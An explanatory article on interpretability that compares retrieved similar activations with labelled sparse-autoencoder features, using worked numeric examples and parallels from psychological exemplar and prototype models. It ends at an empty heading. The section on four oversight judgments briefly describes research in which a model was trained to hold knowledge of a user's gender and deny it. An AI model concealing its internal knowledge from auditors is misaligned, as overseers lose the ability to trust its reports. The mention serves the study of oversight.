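# Retrieved examples or learned features: which better explains what a neural network represents?

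## The two forms of explanation and the judgments they are meant to support

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. As a network processes a sentence or a picture, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, and later layers use those lists to build the output. The raw numbers mean nothing to a person, so researchers commonly explain them in one of two ways. They can show stored inputs for which the network computed a similar list, or name learned features, which are patterns in the numbers that tend to occur with something recognisable in the input. Both kinds of explanation are meant to help people, and lately AI systems, oversee a model by judging what it represents, whether its answer is right, and whether it has any unwanted behaviour.

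Take a language model that is processing a review of a pop song. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an auditor wants to know what it represents at the token "chorus". One way to answer is to hand the auditor five passages from a store of other texts, with the matching token in italics:

- the hook comes back twice before the *verse* is over
- her third album with the same *singer* on backing vocals
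- went in at number nine on the radio chart with that *refrain*
- the video cuts to the dancers on every *chorus*
- written and mixed by the band, *vocals* by the drummer

Another way is to hand over three labels, strongest first: "song lyrics and structure", "names of musicians", "chart positions and sales".

These passages and labels are invented, but the case follows an example that *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) uses to illustrate its method. In that example, an AI agent fetches stored texts that lie close to a given point inside the model and sorts them into themes: song content, artists, charts and radio, visuals, and production credits. An auditor who gets the passages learns that a music video came up and has to decide whether that matters. The labels don't show that videos were involved, so an auditor who gets them doesn't face that decision.

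### Activations, units and directions

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input or one token. It is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per number, so two activations can be near each other or far apart. An *example explanation* explains an activation using real stored inputs, usually those with the closest activations, found by nearest-neighbour search. The workshop report *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019) already called it a "natural approach" to retrieve neighbouring exemplars, meaning stored cases, from a network's vector space. The store can be large. Balasubramanian and Feizi, for example, keep about 26 million activations for each model and layer, each with a snippet of the text around its token.

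A *feature explanation* accounts for an activation by a short list of learned directions that are active in it, usually with a *label* for each, which is a short description in words of what the direction responds to. Most current work gets the directions from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features. Written out, the explanation treats an activation x as roughly

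x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃

where b is a fixed offset, each d is a learned direction, and each z is the strength of that direction in this activation. Every other direction in the dictionary, and there may be a million of them, gets a strength of zero.

A *unit*, or neuron, is a single entry in the list, followed across many inputs. A *direction* is a pattern of weights over all the entries, and a unit is the case where one entry has all the weight. Directions are useful because units are often polysemantic, meaning that one unit responds to several different things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars (Bereska and Gavves, 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*). The leading hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have units by giving each feature its own combination of units, which overlaps with those of other features.

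Learned directions, or features, seem to be easier to interpret than individual neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features significantly easier to interpret on average. For 82% of the features in the sample, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3, so most of the features were not simply copies of single neurons.

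A feature's label is separate from its direction. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) define a feature as a number and a concept as a quality, put into words, that an input may or may not have. A feature is interpretable when its values track the presence of a single concept. A label is therefore a hypothesis about which concept the feature tracks, and it can be false. Bereska and Gavves warn that some of what a network learns may match no human concept, in which case any label would mislead.

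Labels also come from examples. In the basic procedure that Peng and colleagues describe, a language model receives texts on which a feature is strong and texts on which it is weak, and writes a label for what the strong ones share. They print one such label, "Protests or actions of dissent", next to news headlines that activate the feature. Most are about marches and demonstrations, but one begins "It Would Be Revolting To Not Stand Up For What You Believe", which looks like a pun. Someone who read only the label would probably not guess that the feature responds to this headline.

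### Input attribution is something else

Many user studies compare "feature-based" with "example-based" explanations, but they usually do not directly test the two forms above. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), a feature-based explanation is an *input attribution*, a set of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. The "features" are things like a person's years of schooling or a word in a biography. For the song review, input attribution might highlight "lands harder" as the phrase that pushed a model towards the verdict "positive", but it would not show what the model represented internally when it processed that phrase.

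La Rosa (2024), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, distinguishes attribution, which explains a model's output in terms of its input, from learned features, which describe what a component of the network picked up in training. The distinction matters for reading the evidence because, according to Chen and colleagues, most earlier experiments on AI decision support used attribution. An experiment in which people do better with examples than with highlighted words doesn't test labelled internal features, so one can only argue by analogy about whether those features would have done better or worse.

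"Example-based" has its own ambiguity. Chen and colleagues note that some methods pick training cases that are representative of a whole class, which they call prototypes, while others pick cases that resemble the one at hand. Their own participants saw two similar training cases, each with the model's prediction and the true answer. That is more than our auditor got with the five song passages, since the true answers show where the model has gone wrong before. (Psychologists use "prototype" differently, for a summary such as an average that need not match any real case, and have long set prototype theories of categories against exemplar theories.)

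### What the explanation is about

An explanation can concern one activation, such as the model's state at "chorus" in this review. It can concern what one unit or feature, such as feature 40,112, responds to across all inputs. Or it can concern one output, such as the verdict that the review is positive. Examples and labels can explain any of these. For a unit or feature, the usual examples are its *top-activating examples*, the inputs in some dataset on which it responds most strongly.

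Readers can easily confuse these judgments. The label "names of musicians" describes a feature across all inputs, and whoever wrote it probably looked at strong responses. When the same label is used to explain one activation, where the feature may be only weakly active, the reader takes a general description as an account of a particular case, which it may fit badly. Explanations by example have a related problem when they are used to explain an output. Five passages can have representations similar to the review's in the middle of the network for reasons that had no effect on the verdict.

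### Four judgments

An *oversight judgment* is a verdict by a person or an AI investigator on what a model represents, whether its output is right, or whether it has an unwanted behaviour. An explanation might help with any of these tasks:

- Predicting behaviour on a new input: someone who has watched an image classifier at work says whether it will call the next picture "baseball".
- Catching a wrong output: a reviewer rejects a model's estimate of a man's income after seeing that it misjudged two people much like him.
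- Keeping one's own judgment of the case sound: a person who can see that a photo shows football still says so after looking at the baseball pictures that the model places near it.
- Discovering an unknown property of the model: an auditor works out that a chatbot has formed a belief about the user's gender, although it denies having one.

The standard test of prediction is *forward simulation*. As *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) defines it, a person receives an input and an explanation and has to say what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. A variant, counterfactual simulation, asks what would have to change in the input for the model to change its answer. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested forward simulation with 200 participants, who saw line plots with the supposedly decisive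 stretch highlighted and guessed whether a simulated AI would call each one Class A or Class B. Participants learned the AI's answer after each guess in the first 20 trials but not in the next 20, and only the latter were scored. The researchers varied how accurately the highlighting matched the stretch that really decided the answer, from 100% down to 55%. Participants guessed less accurately at 70% and 55% than with perfect highlighting.

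The test has weak points. According to *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), researchers in three earlier studies tested people on the same items whose explanations they had just seen, so participants could have answered from memory. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem, but some participants still predicted the AI well while describing the wrong pattern when asked what it was using.

When AI systems replace human participants, a further problem is that they can score well without seeing an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict a text classifier's answers from only a description of the task and the names of the classes. On several datasets the models scored above 0.7. The classifier was right on half of the test examples, so always giving the true answer would have scored 0.5. The language models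 must therefore have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. A forward simulation score means little until one subtracts the score the same participant gets with no explanation.

Catching a model's errors takes a different skill from predicting its outputs, because someone can know exactly what a model will say without knowing that it is wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that attribution scores show at most how the model decides, so the person needs their own knowledge of how the case should be decided. Researchers worry most here about *overreliance*, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also includes cases where someone hands a task to a system that should not have it, and stresses that overreliance is a behaviour rather than a feeling, so a person can overrely on a model they distrust.

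The opposite failure is under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reserve "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. Overall accuracy can hide whether people do this. If a model is right nine times in ten, a person who accepts all its advice will also be right nine times in ten. That may be better than they would do alone, but they will have caught none of the model's errors. Raees and Papangelis therefore included only experiments that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics. Of the 22 that qualified, 20 used novices, so the findings may not apply to trained auditors.

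Few studies examine how an explanation changes a person's own view of the case. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, found such an effect by accident. Their participants said whether a picture was about baseball, then predicted what a classifier would say. In the first block of trials, one group judged 98.9% of the pictures correctly. The researchers then began showing this group each picture's neighbours, the four pictures nearest to it in a map of the classifier's internal features, and the group's own accuracy fell to 92.4% in one block and 93.4% in the next. A control group that saw no neighbours stayed at about 98%. The drop is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers had chosen pictures whose neighbours often came from the wrong class, but it occurred on pictures that were easy to judge.

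Discovery differs from the other tasks because the overseer cannot say in advance what to look for. Peng and colleagues stress that detecting a concept one can already name, such as whether a text mentions dogs, is different from finding out which concept matters. The gender case in the list above comes from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), where researchers trained a model to know the user's gender, which it refused to admit when asked. This is a fairly easy test of discovery because the AI auditor is told what kind of secret to expect and only has to choose between two answers. In a companion test, the secret is a word, so there are far more possible wrong answers.

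### Why the choice is open

A retrieved example keeps all the detail of the original text. The passage about the music video includes things that no one thought to label, and a reader can go back to it with a new question. Balasubramanian and Feizi argue, in database terms, that a store of activations with their texts is lossless, while a sparse autoencoder compresses a similar store into a fixed dictionary and loses whatever it represents poorly. Peng and colleagues, who favor sparse autoencoders much more, agree at least that a reconstruction from a few features holds strictly less information than the activation it replaces.

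Retrieved examples are detailed, but the reader has to work out what they have in common. The five song passages could show that the model represents music, song structure, or just the sort of prose that music journalists write. The method can also return only texts that are in its store. When Balasubramanian and Feizi tried it on summaries of bills before the US Congress, the nearest stored texts missed what the bills were about, because the store held so few legal documents. The method recovered after they added a small set, but they could see what was missing because they knew what the bills were about. An auditor with an unfamiliar activation would have seen five passages as usual, with no sign that the store lacked relevant texts.

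A feature explanation gives readers a label, so they don't have to infer what the feature represents from examples. This helps when the label is right and precise. Peng and colleagues give the case of a language model that wrote a couplet whose second line ends in "rabbit". Researchers found a "rabbit" feature active before the model began that line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme, and further experiments confirmed this. If the feature had responded to all animals, they could hardly have distinguished planning from improvisation. Coarse labels are common, though. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that the labels from their sparse autoencoder were often generic, and that their own method described the same activations more specifically. But in their method an agent studies the retrieved passages and returns a list of concepts, so the comparison was between two sets of labels.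 A person with only the passages would have had to infer the concepts.

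## How each explanation is computed from activations

For both kinds of explanation, researchers run a model over a large amount of text and record its activation at one layer for every token. To explain by example, they keep these records and search them each time they want to understand a new activation. To explain by features, they train a sparse autoencoder on the records and afterwards need only the dictionary of directions it learned.

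### Retrieving similar activations

Balasubramanian and Feizi built their store from about 3,900 documents, nearly half of them web pages. They ran the model over the documents in chunks of 1,024 tokens and saved each activation with the text around its token. Explaining a new activation then takes four steps:

1. Subtract the corpus mean, which is the average activation over a large sample of the stored text. The stored activations go through the same subtraction when they enter the database.
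2. Remove the part of the result that lies along the top ten principal components, the directions in which the stored activations vary most.
3. Search the store for the vectors that have the largest inner product with what is left.
4. Show the text around each of those vectors, with the matching token marked.

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Dividing it by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The two measures give much the same ranking if the stored vectors have similar lengths. Balasubramanian and Feizi have 26 million vectors to search, so they use an index that finds approximate matches.

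The first step, centring, is needed because raw activations have a lot in common whatever the text is about. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports that in the middle layers of a model that generates both text and images, two random activations of the same type have a cosine of about 0.75. Gemma 2, the family of Google models that Balasubramanian and Feizi studied, shows a similar pattern. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that in its deeper layers, the average activations for each vocabulary item form a cloud far from zero, and their typical distance from the cloud's centre is only 0.6 to 0.7 times the centre's distance from zero.

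A little algebra shows how this spoils a search. Write m for the mean, so that the new activation is m + v and a stored one is m + s. Their inner product is

(m + v) · (m + s) = m · m + m · v + m · s + v · s

The first two terms are the same for every stored item, so they don't affect the ranking. The last term, v · s, is useful because it measures what the two activations share beyond the average. But the term m · s doesn't depend on the new activation, so a stored item with a large m · s ranks high for every query. When the mean is long, these generic items outrank the relevant ones. Subtracting m from both activations leaves only v · s.

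The second step comes from older work on word vectors, which give each word a single list of numbers. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that the mean of all the word vectors was between a sixth and a half as long as a typical one. After they subtracted it, a few directions still dominated, and the strongest of these largely tracked how common a word was. Removing those directions as well improved results on 21 sentence-similarity datasets by 4% on average. This is unusual, because simplifying data usually means discarding the weakest directions and keeping the strongest.

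Generic matches can remain after both steps, so Balasubramanian and Feizi let their agent exclude stored items whose token is a punctuation mark, a digit or a very common word such as "the".

Centring can also make comparisons less accurate. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) examines how well the distances between a model's activations for 169 demographic groups match survey data. Centring raised the correlation over all the groups from 0.185 to 0.301, but lowered it among groups of the same type, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375. It may be a better default for telling unrelated texts apart than for distinguishing similar ones.

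Some bad neighbours are hubs, points that are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, random points tend to be nearly the same distance apart, so a point slightly closer to the middle can become a hub. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs in five language models, using sets of 50,000 short text fragments. They counted a fragment as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. They found hubs, which were not similar in meaning to the fragments around them. Their main measure was straight-line distance, which centring doesn't change because it shifts every point by the same amount. They recommend a separate correction for hubs. An auditor without such a correction could at least check whether the same passage keeps turning up for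 unrelated activations.

### Learning a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a strength z for each feature in the dictionary, and the decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the activation:

zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

Here M is the number of features, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has one vector, w, that detects it and another, d, that is its direction in the rebuilt activation x̂. Training adjusts all of these, together with the offsets b and c, to make a loss as small as possible over a large number of activations:

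loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, which pushes most strengths to zero. A larger λ gives shorter explanations and worse reconstructions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* and *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) both give essentially this loss. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also multiplies each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every z and lengthening every d to match, without making the explanation sparser.

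Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) use a different penalty in *Gemma Scope*, their public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2. The penalty grows with the number of active features, regardless of their strength. Each feature also has its own learned threshold. Strengths above the threshold stay unchanged, and those below it become zero. During training, they subtract b from the activation before encoding it, which has a similar effect to centring.

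The resulting explanation is still long. In the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, which had about 1, 4 and 34 million features, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Together, these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to about a third of the variance was missing from the explanation even before the features were labeled.

Researchers also have to choose which active features to show. For their comparison, Balasubramanian and Feizi multiplied each feature's strength by log(1/f), where f is the share of tokens on which the feature is active, and then favored features active on fewer than 1% of tokens. With natural logarithms, a feature of strength 5 that is active on half of all tokens scores about 3.5, while a feature of strength 1 that is active on one token in 10,000 scores about 9.2. This serves the same purpose as removing the top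 principal components in retrieval. In both cases the strongest signal is often generic, and researchers decide in advance that the reader doesn't want it.

### Writing the labels

Each feature in a trained dictionary is a direction without a name. There are far too many to name by hand, so researchers use a language model to describe them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) run the model being studied and its autoencoder over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they show a second language model 40 of the passages that activate it, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens highlighted and their activation strengths listed. The second model describes what the passages have in common.

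To test the label, a second prompt gives a language model the label and a mixture of passages, and the model has to pick out those that activate the feature. One feature was active in phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and its label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".

The choice of passages affects the label. Wang and colleagues use the simplest method, which is to show the tokens on which the feature is strongest. Paulo and colleagues found that labels from top examples alone tend to be short and specific but miss many weaker cases. When they took passages evenly from all levels of strength, some labels became too broad to be useful.

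Labels can also go through several rounds of testing. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that writes 12 texts that should activate a feature if the label is right, and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them all through the model and revises the label. The one-shot label for one feature was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but after testing, the agent concluded that the feature responds to informal French.

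With the two stronger labelling models, a refined label ranked first for about 80% of features. But each one-shot label was compared with up to four refined labels, so a random choice would also have favoured a refined label up to 80% of the time. The French case is stronger evidence, but it is only one case.

### One activation explained both ways

Suppose the activation at "chorus" in the song review has only three numbers, with the mean already subtracted: a = (0.9, 0.4, 0.1). Suppose also that the dictionary consists of the three axes, labeled "song structure", "charts and sales" and "music videos".

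With an activity threshold of 0.2, the first two features are active and the third is not. The feature explanation is "song structure" at 0.9 and "charts and sales" at 0.4. The decoder returns (0.9, 0.4, 0), and the 0.1 for music videos is lost.

Dropping the third feature lowers the loss. If the penalty counts active features and λ is 0.04, keeping the third feature would add 0.04 to the penalty and reduce the squared error by only 0.01. Keeping the second also adds 0.04, but reduces the error by 0.16. The other penalty, which grows with feature strength, would need a λ of 0.2 to set the third feature to zero. It would then also subtract 0.1 from each of the others, leaving 0.8 and 0.3, which are slightly too low.

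The example explanation uses a store of four passages, three from the earlier list and one new. The last column gives the cosines after the query's axis 1 component is set to zero, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.1).

| Passage | Vector | Cosine with a | Cosine without axis 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1: the hook comes back twice before the *verse* is over | (1, 0, 0) | 0.91 | 0 |
| e2: went in at number nine on the radio chart with that *refrain* | (0.8, 0.5, 0) | 0.99 | 0.51 |
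| e3: the album sold half as many copies in its second *week* | (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| e4: the video cuts to the dancers on every *chorus* | (0.6, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.66 | 0.29 |

The best match is e2, and it is an excellent one. It blends the two main themes in roughly the right proportions, but a reader can't tell from it whether the model represents one theme or two. The passage almost purely about sales, e3, ranks last. In a store of 26 million passages, thousands might rank above it, and someone who looked at only the top ten would probably never see it. It ranks first only when the song theme is removed.

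The video passage ranks third, although a has very little to do with videos. Its inner product with a is 0.66, of which 0.54 comes from the song axis and 0.08 from the video axis. So the example explanation makes the video look more important than it is, while the feature explanation leaves it out.

Centring prevents an entry that is large in every vector from dominating the inner products. In the same example, suppose the raw vectors had a fourth entry, which averaged 3 over the whole store and was exactly 3 for a and the four passages. Suppose the store also contained a comma with the raw vector (0, 0, 0, 3.5). Without centring, the comma's inner product with a is 10.5, so it ranks above e2, which scores 9.92. After centring, the comma scores 0 and e2 scores 0.92.

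### Directions from examples, and labels from examples

In practice nobody hands a retrieval agent the right axis to remove. Balasubramanian and Feizi's agent, HARP, has to make its own directions from the passages it finds. It picks some that share a theme, averages their vectors, and scales the result to length 1. It can also subtract the average of a second group that lacks the theme:

u = (mean of passages with the theme − mean of passages without it) / length of that difference

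The agent then removes u from the original activation and searches again. If the theme still appears in the new results, the agent tries other passages or removes several directions at once. If the theme is gone, the agent names it and looks for the next one.

In the example, the agent might average e1 and e2 because both are about songs. That gives (0.9, 0.25, 0), which points partly towards charts. Removing this direction leaves about (−0.04, 0.14, 0.1). The sales passage e3 still comes first, now with a cosine of 0.82, but the removal also takes away almost two-thirds of the charts component. If the agent had used e1 alone, it would have removed only the song axis, so what it finds second depends on which passages it grouped first.

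HARP returns a list of named concepts, each with one or more directions. This is a feature explanation, although it comes from retrieved examples and the agent makes the directions as it runs. Labels for a learned dictionary also come from examples. Sorting the four passages by their first number puts e1, e2 and e4 on top, and a language model could label that axis "song structure" from what they share. Sorting by the second number puts e3 and e2 on top, which suggests "charts and sales". Marin-Llobet and Ferrando combine the two forms differently. To find features for a topic, their system links each text to its nearest neighbours, measured by their active features, and then looks for features that are unusually strong in one cluster.

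So how an explanation is computed doesn't determine which form the overseer gets. Judgments of how well people or AI investigators do with each form should be based on whether they see passages, labels or both.

### A "lossy database"

Balasubramanian and Feizi suggest viewing a sparse autoencoder as a "lossy database" because it compresses its training data and loses some of it. If training only compresses the data, an agent that can search the uncompressed records should do at least as well. HARP, an agent of this kind, beat the autoencoder on the tasks they tried.

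The description is right about the 0.1 in the worked example, which is missing from the feature explanation but remains in the stored vectors. But it leaves out a benefit of compression, which is that learned features can describe a combination that no stored passage contains. For example, suppose an activation is (0, 0.7, 0.7), perhaps from an article on the week's most-watched music videos. The dictionary describes it exactly, as "charts and sales" plus "music videos". The nearest passage, e3, has a cosine of 0.78 and is only about sales. A reader who also looked at e4 might work out the combination, but would have to guess which parts of each passage mattered.

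HARP's store also loses some information. It keeps the activations at reduced numerical precision, with only a short window of text around each token. It is also much smaller than the training data of the autoencoder it is compared with. Balasubramanian and Feizi put that data at around 1 billion activations, but Lieberum and colleagues list 8 billion tokens for dictionaries of that size. By the second figure, the store holds about one activation for every 300 used to train the autoencoder. This makes HARP's results more impressive, but it also means that HARP was not searching a lossless copy of the autoencoder's training data.

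### What each costs

Building a store requires no training, only one pass of the model over the documents. HARP's index for one layer fits on a single machine with a solid-state drive. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2021) describes a similar store, used to help a language model predict text, that takes up about 200 gigabytes for 103 million records.

The computing power and storage needed to train dictionaries depend heavily on the project's scale. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 autoencoders, using over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The activations for a single location in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model filled about 100 tebibytes (110,000 gigabytes).

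Training a single dictionary takes much less compute. Lieberum and colleagues report that each training step for a dictionary with 131,000 features takes 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPU chips. At 4,096 activations per step, training on 8 billion activations takes about a day, not counting the time to produce them. At the low end, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes training autoencoders for a small Gemma 2 model on 50 million tokens, about twice the size of HARP's store.

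Labeling the features adds little to this cost. Paulo and colleagues estimate $200 for a million features, or $0.0002 per label. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando arrive at the same figure for one-shot labels, and at about $0.006 for a label that their agent has refined with a small model. With the most expensive model in their price list, a refined label would cost about $0.12, or $124,000 for a million features.

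Explaining a new activation takes less work with the dictionary, because the encoder needs only one pass and the labels already exist. Looking up neighbours is also fast, but then a person has to read them. If an agent reads them instead, it has to call a language model repeatedly. HARP may take up to 25 rounds to find the main concepts in one activation. Balasubramanian and Feizi acknowledge that each query takes more compute than a pass through an autoencoder, though far less than training one. A team with a few dozen activations to explain would probably save money with a store. An agent of this kind would be far too slow and expensive to monitor every token a model produces.

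Retrieval has its clearest advantage in covering a new domain. One runs the model over relevant documents and adds the results to the store, as Balasubramanian and Feizi did with legal texts. Earlier work on text prediction had already shown how much this can achieve without training. *Generalization through Memorization* (2019) took a language model trained on 100 million tokens and let it look up neighbours in a store of 3 billion. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell from 19.59 to 13.73, which was better than training a model on all 3 billion tokens.

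To cover a new domain with learned features, one has to retrain the existing dictionary or train another, and then write new labels. A research group with 50 million tokens of suitable text can manage this, but an auditor who needs an answer the same afternoon would find it much easier to add documents to a store.

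## Formal models of categories: when examples and summaries predict the same thing

Psychologists who study categories face a similar choice between examples and summaries. Exemplar theories hold that someone who has learned to recognise birds remembers many individual birds and compares each new animal with them. Prototype theories hold that people compare the animal with a summary, usually the average of the birds they have seen. Both theories have been written as formulas, so researchers can calculate when they predict the same judgment and when they differ.

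### The two formulas

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people's judgments come only from stored exemplars, whereas most theories at the time relied at least partly on information about the category as a whole. In their account, a new item, the probe, cues the retrieval of similar stored items, much as an activation does in a nearest-neighbour search.

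Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model (1986) gave this idea its standard form. With two categories, the probability that someone puts a probe x in category A is

P(A) = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

S_A = sum, over every stored member a of A, of exp(−c · d(x, a))

where d is the distance between two items. Each stored member contributes a similarity that is 1 if it matches the probe exactly and approaches 0 as it gets further away. With more categories, the denominator includes all their sums. The full model also has a bias towards one category or another, which the examples below leave out.

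The prototype model keeps the rule for P(A) but has only one term per category:

S_A = exp(−c · d(x, average of A))

The sensitivity c sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Two items one unit apart have a similarity of 0.37 if c is 1, and 0.05 if c is 3. The exponential shape comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard. He found that the tendency to carry a learned response over from one stimulus to another falls exponentially with the distance between them, in different species and for different kinds of stimulus (Lee, Wills and Schlegelmilch, 2026, *Is Generalization General?*). Distance here means perceived difference, not physical difference.

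When items vary in more than one way, the distance includes attention weights. For two dimensions, a common version is

d(x, a) = w · |x₁ − a₁| + (1 − w) · |x₂ − a₂|

When w is 1, only the first dimension counts, and when w is 0, only the second does. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the overall similarity is the product of the similarities on each dimension. One large mismatch on a dimension that counts is therefore enough to make two items dissimilar.

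Rosseel and De Schryver say in *Secondary generalization in categorization* that every exemplar model assumes that learning a category involves no abstraction. The attention weights make this hard to accept in full. A weight specifies which dimension matters for the whole task, and no single stored item contains that information. The weight can also decide the answer. If a probe is close to A's members in size but has the colour of B's, changing w from 1 to 0 switches which category the model favours, even though the stored items stay the same.

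Retrieval from a neural network similarly involves choosing how much weight to give each direction. Balasubramanian and Feizi remove the ten strongest directions before searching, which in effect gives those directions a weight of zero.

### An exception that the average hides

Suppose the items lie on a line, with category A's members at 1, 2 and 9 and category B's at 5, 6 and 7. The probe is at 8.5, and c is 1.

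| Stored member | Category | Distance from 8.5 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | A | 0.5 | 0.607 |
| 7 | B | 1.5 | 0.223 |
| 6 | B | 2.5 | 0.082 |
| 5 | B | 3.5 | 0.030 |
| 2 | A | 6.5 | 0.002 |
| 1 | A | 7.5 | 0.001 |

The similarities add up to 0.609 for A and 0.335 for B, so the exemplar model gives A a probability of 0.64. Nearly all of A's total comes from the member at 9.

The averages are 4 for A and 6 for B. The probe is 4.5 from A's average and 2.5 from B's, which gives similarities of 0.011 and 0.082. The prototype model therefore gives A a probability of only 0.12. It represents A by a point where A has no members, and that point doesn't record that one member is at 9.

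Someone who looks at the nearest examples may not reach the exemplar model's answer. Three of the five nearest members belong to B, so a reader who counted them would choose B. The formula favours A because it gives far more weight to the closest member, which belongs to A. An auditor who receives five passages without their distances can't do this calculation.

The exemplar model is also sensitive to repetition. If the store held two copies of each member of B, B's total would double and the probability of A would fall from 0.64 to 0.48. The averages would not change, so the prototype model's probability of A would stay at 0.12.

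The disagreement between the models depends on the exception. If A's third member were at 3 instead of 9, both models would give A a probability of 0.018 for the same probe. The agreement would be exact because the members of each category would be spread in the same way around their average. For any probe outside both groups, each category's summed similarity in the exemplar model would then be about 4.09 times its similarity in the prototype model, and this shared factor cancels when A's similarity is divided by the total. The models would still differ slightly for probes that lie among a category's members, but a summary would do nearly as well as the full list.

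### Between one average and every member

A category can also have several prototypes, each the average of some of its members. If we split A into a pair, 1 and 2, and a single member, 9, its prototypes are 1.5 and 9, while B keeps its one prototype at 6. Adding up the similarities as before gives A a probability of 0.88.

This is an instance of the varying abstraction model, which Wolf Vanpaemel and Gert Storms developed. It allows every possible way of merging a category's members into groups and represents each group by its average. *Exemplars, Prototypes, Similarities and Rules in Category Representation* (Lee and Vanpaemel, 2007) shows the 15 possibilities for a category of four items, including the exemplar model, which merges nothing, and the prototype model, which merges everything. A category of three items has five possibilities. The table lists them for A, with B's prototype at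 6 throughout.

| Grouping of A's members | Points representing A | P(A), similarities summed | P(A), weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| all separate | 1, 2, 9 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 1 with 2 | 1.5, 9 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 2 with 9 | 1, 5.5 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 1 with 9 | 2, 5 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| all together | 4 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The number of points matters much less than which members they combine. The three groupings that use two points give answers from 0.28 to 0.88. Merging 1 with 2 barely changes the answer, but merging 9 with either of them hides the exception. Lee and Vanpaemel extend the model with a process that starts from separate exemplars and merges them one pair at a time, with an adjustable preference for similar pairs. With a strong preference, the process would merge 1 and 2 first.

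Even the row with every member separate is well above the full exemplar model's 0.64, because B contributes one similarity in the table instead of three. The last column removes most of this effect by weighting each group by its share of the category's members. Griffiths, Canini and colleagues (2007) describe both approaches in *Unifying Rational Models of Categorization via the Hierarchical Dirichlet Process*. The varying abstraction model just adds up the similarities. Yves Rosseel's 2002 mixture model also gives each cluster a probability that a new member will come from it, and group size is a natural estimate of that probability.

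Griffiths and colleagues treat all these models as ways to estimate how likely a category is to produce a given item. An exemplar model places a small hump of probability on every known member and adds the humps together. A prototype model assumes a single hump of a known shape and estimates its position. The exemplar method can fit a category of any shape but needs more data to do so reliably. With only three members, the point at 9 might be a genuine exception or a mislabeled B, and if it was mislabeled, the prototype model's 0.12 was the better answer.

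So the right amount of merging depends on the category, and some models infer it from the data. In one by the psychologist John Anderson, each new item either joins an existing cluster or starts a new one. It is more likely to join a cluster that is large or whose members resemble it. *Relation between the Rational Model and the Context Model of Categorization* proves that Medin and Schaffer's model is a special case of Anderson's, in which every cluster holds one exemplar. Griffiths and colleagues let each category have its own number of clusters, which allowed their model to reproduce a shift in human judgments from prototypes early in training to exemplars later.

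Labels for learned features don't fit neatly into this range, because they are often more like rules than averages. "Names of musicians" specifies what belongs in the category without describing a typical musician. Rosseel and De Schryver discuss a model by André Vandierendonck in which a rule covers a range of values, and an exemplar is a range of zero width. Items inside the range count as perfect matches, and for items outside it, similarity decreases with distance from the nearest edge. On the line, B could safely become "5 to 7", but "1 to 9", which is true of every member of A, would also cover all of B. A label can become too broad in the same way when its writer stretches it to include one unusual case.

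### Different stores, same answers

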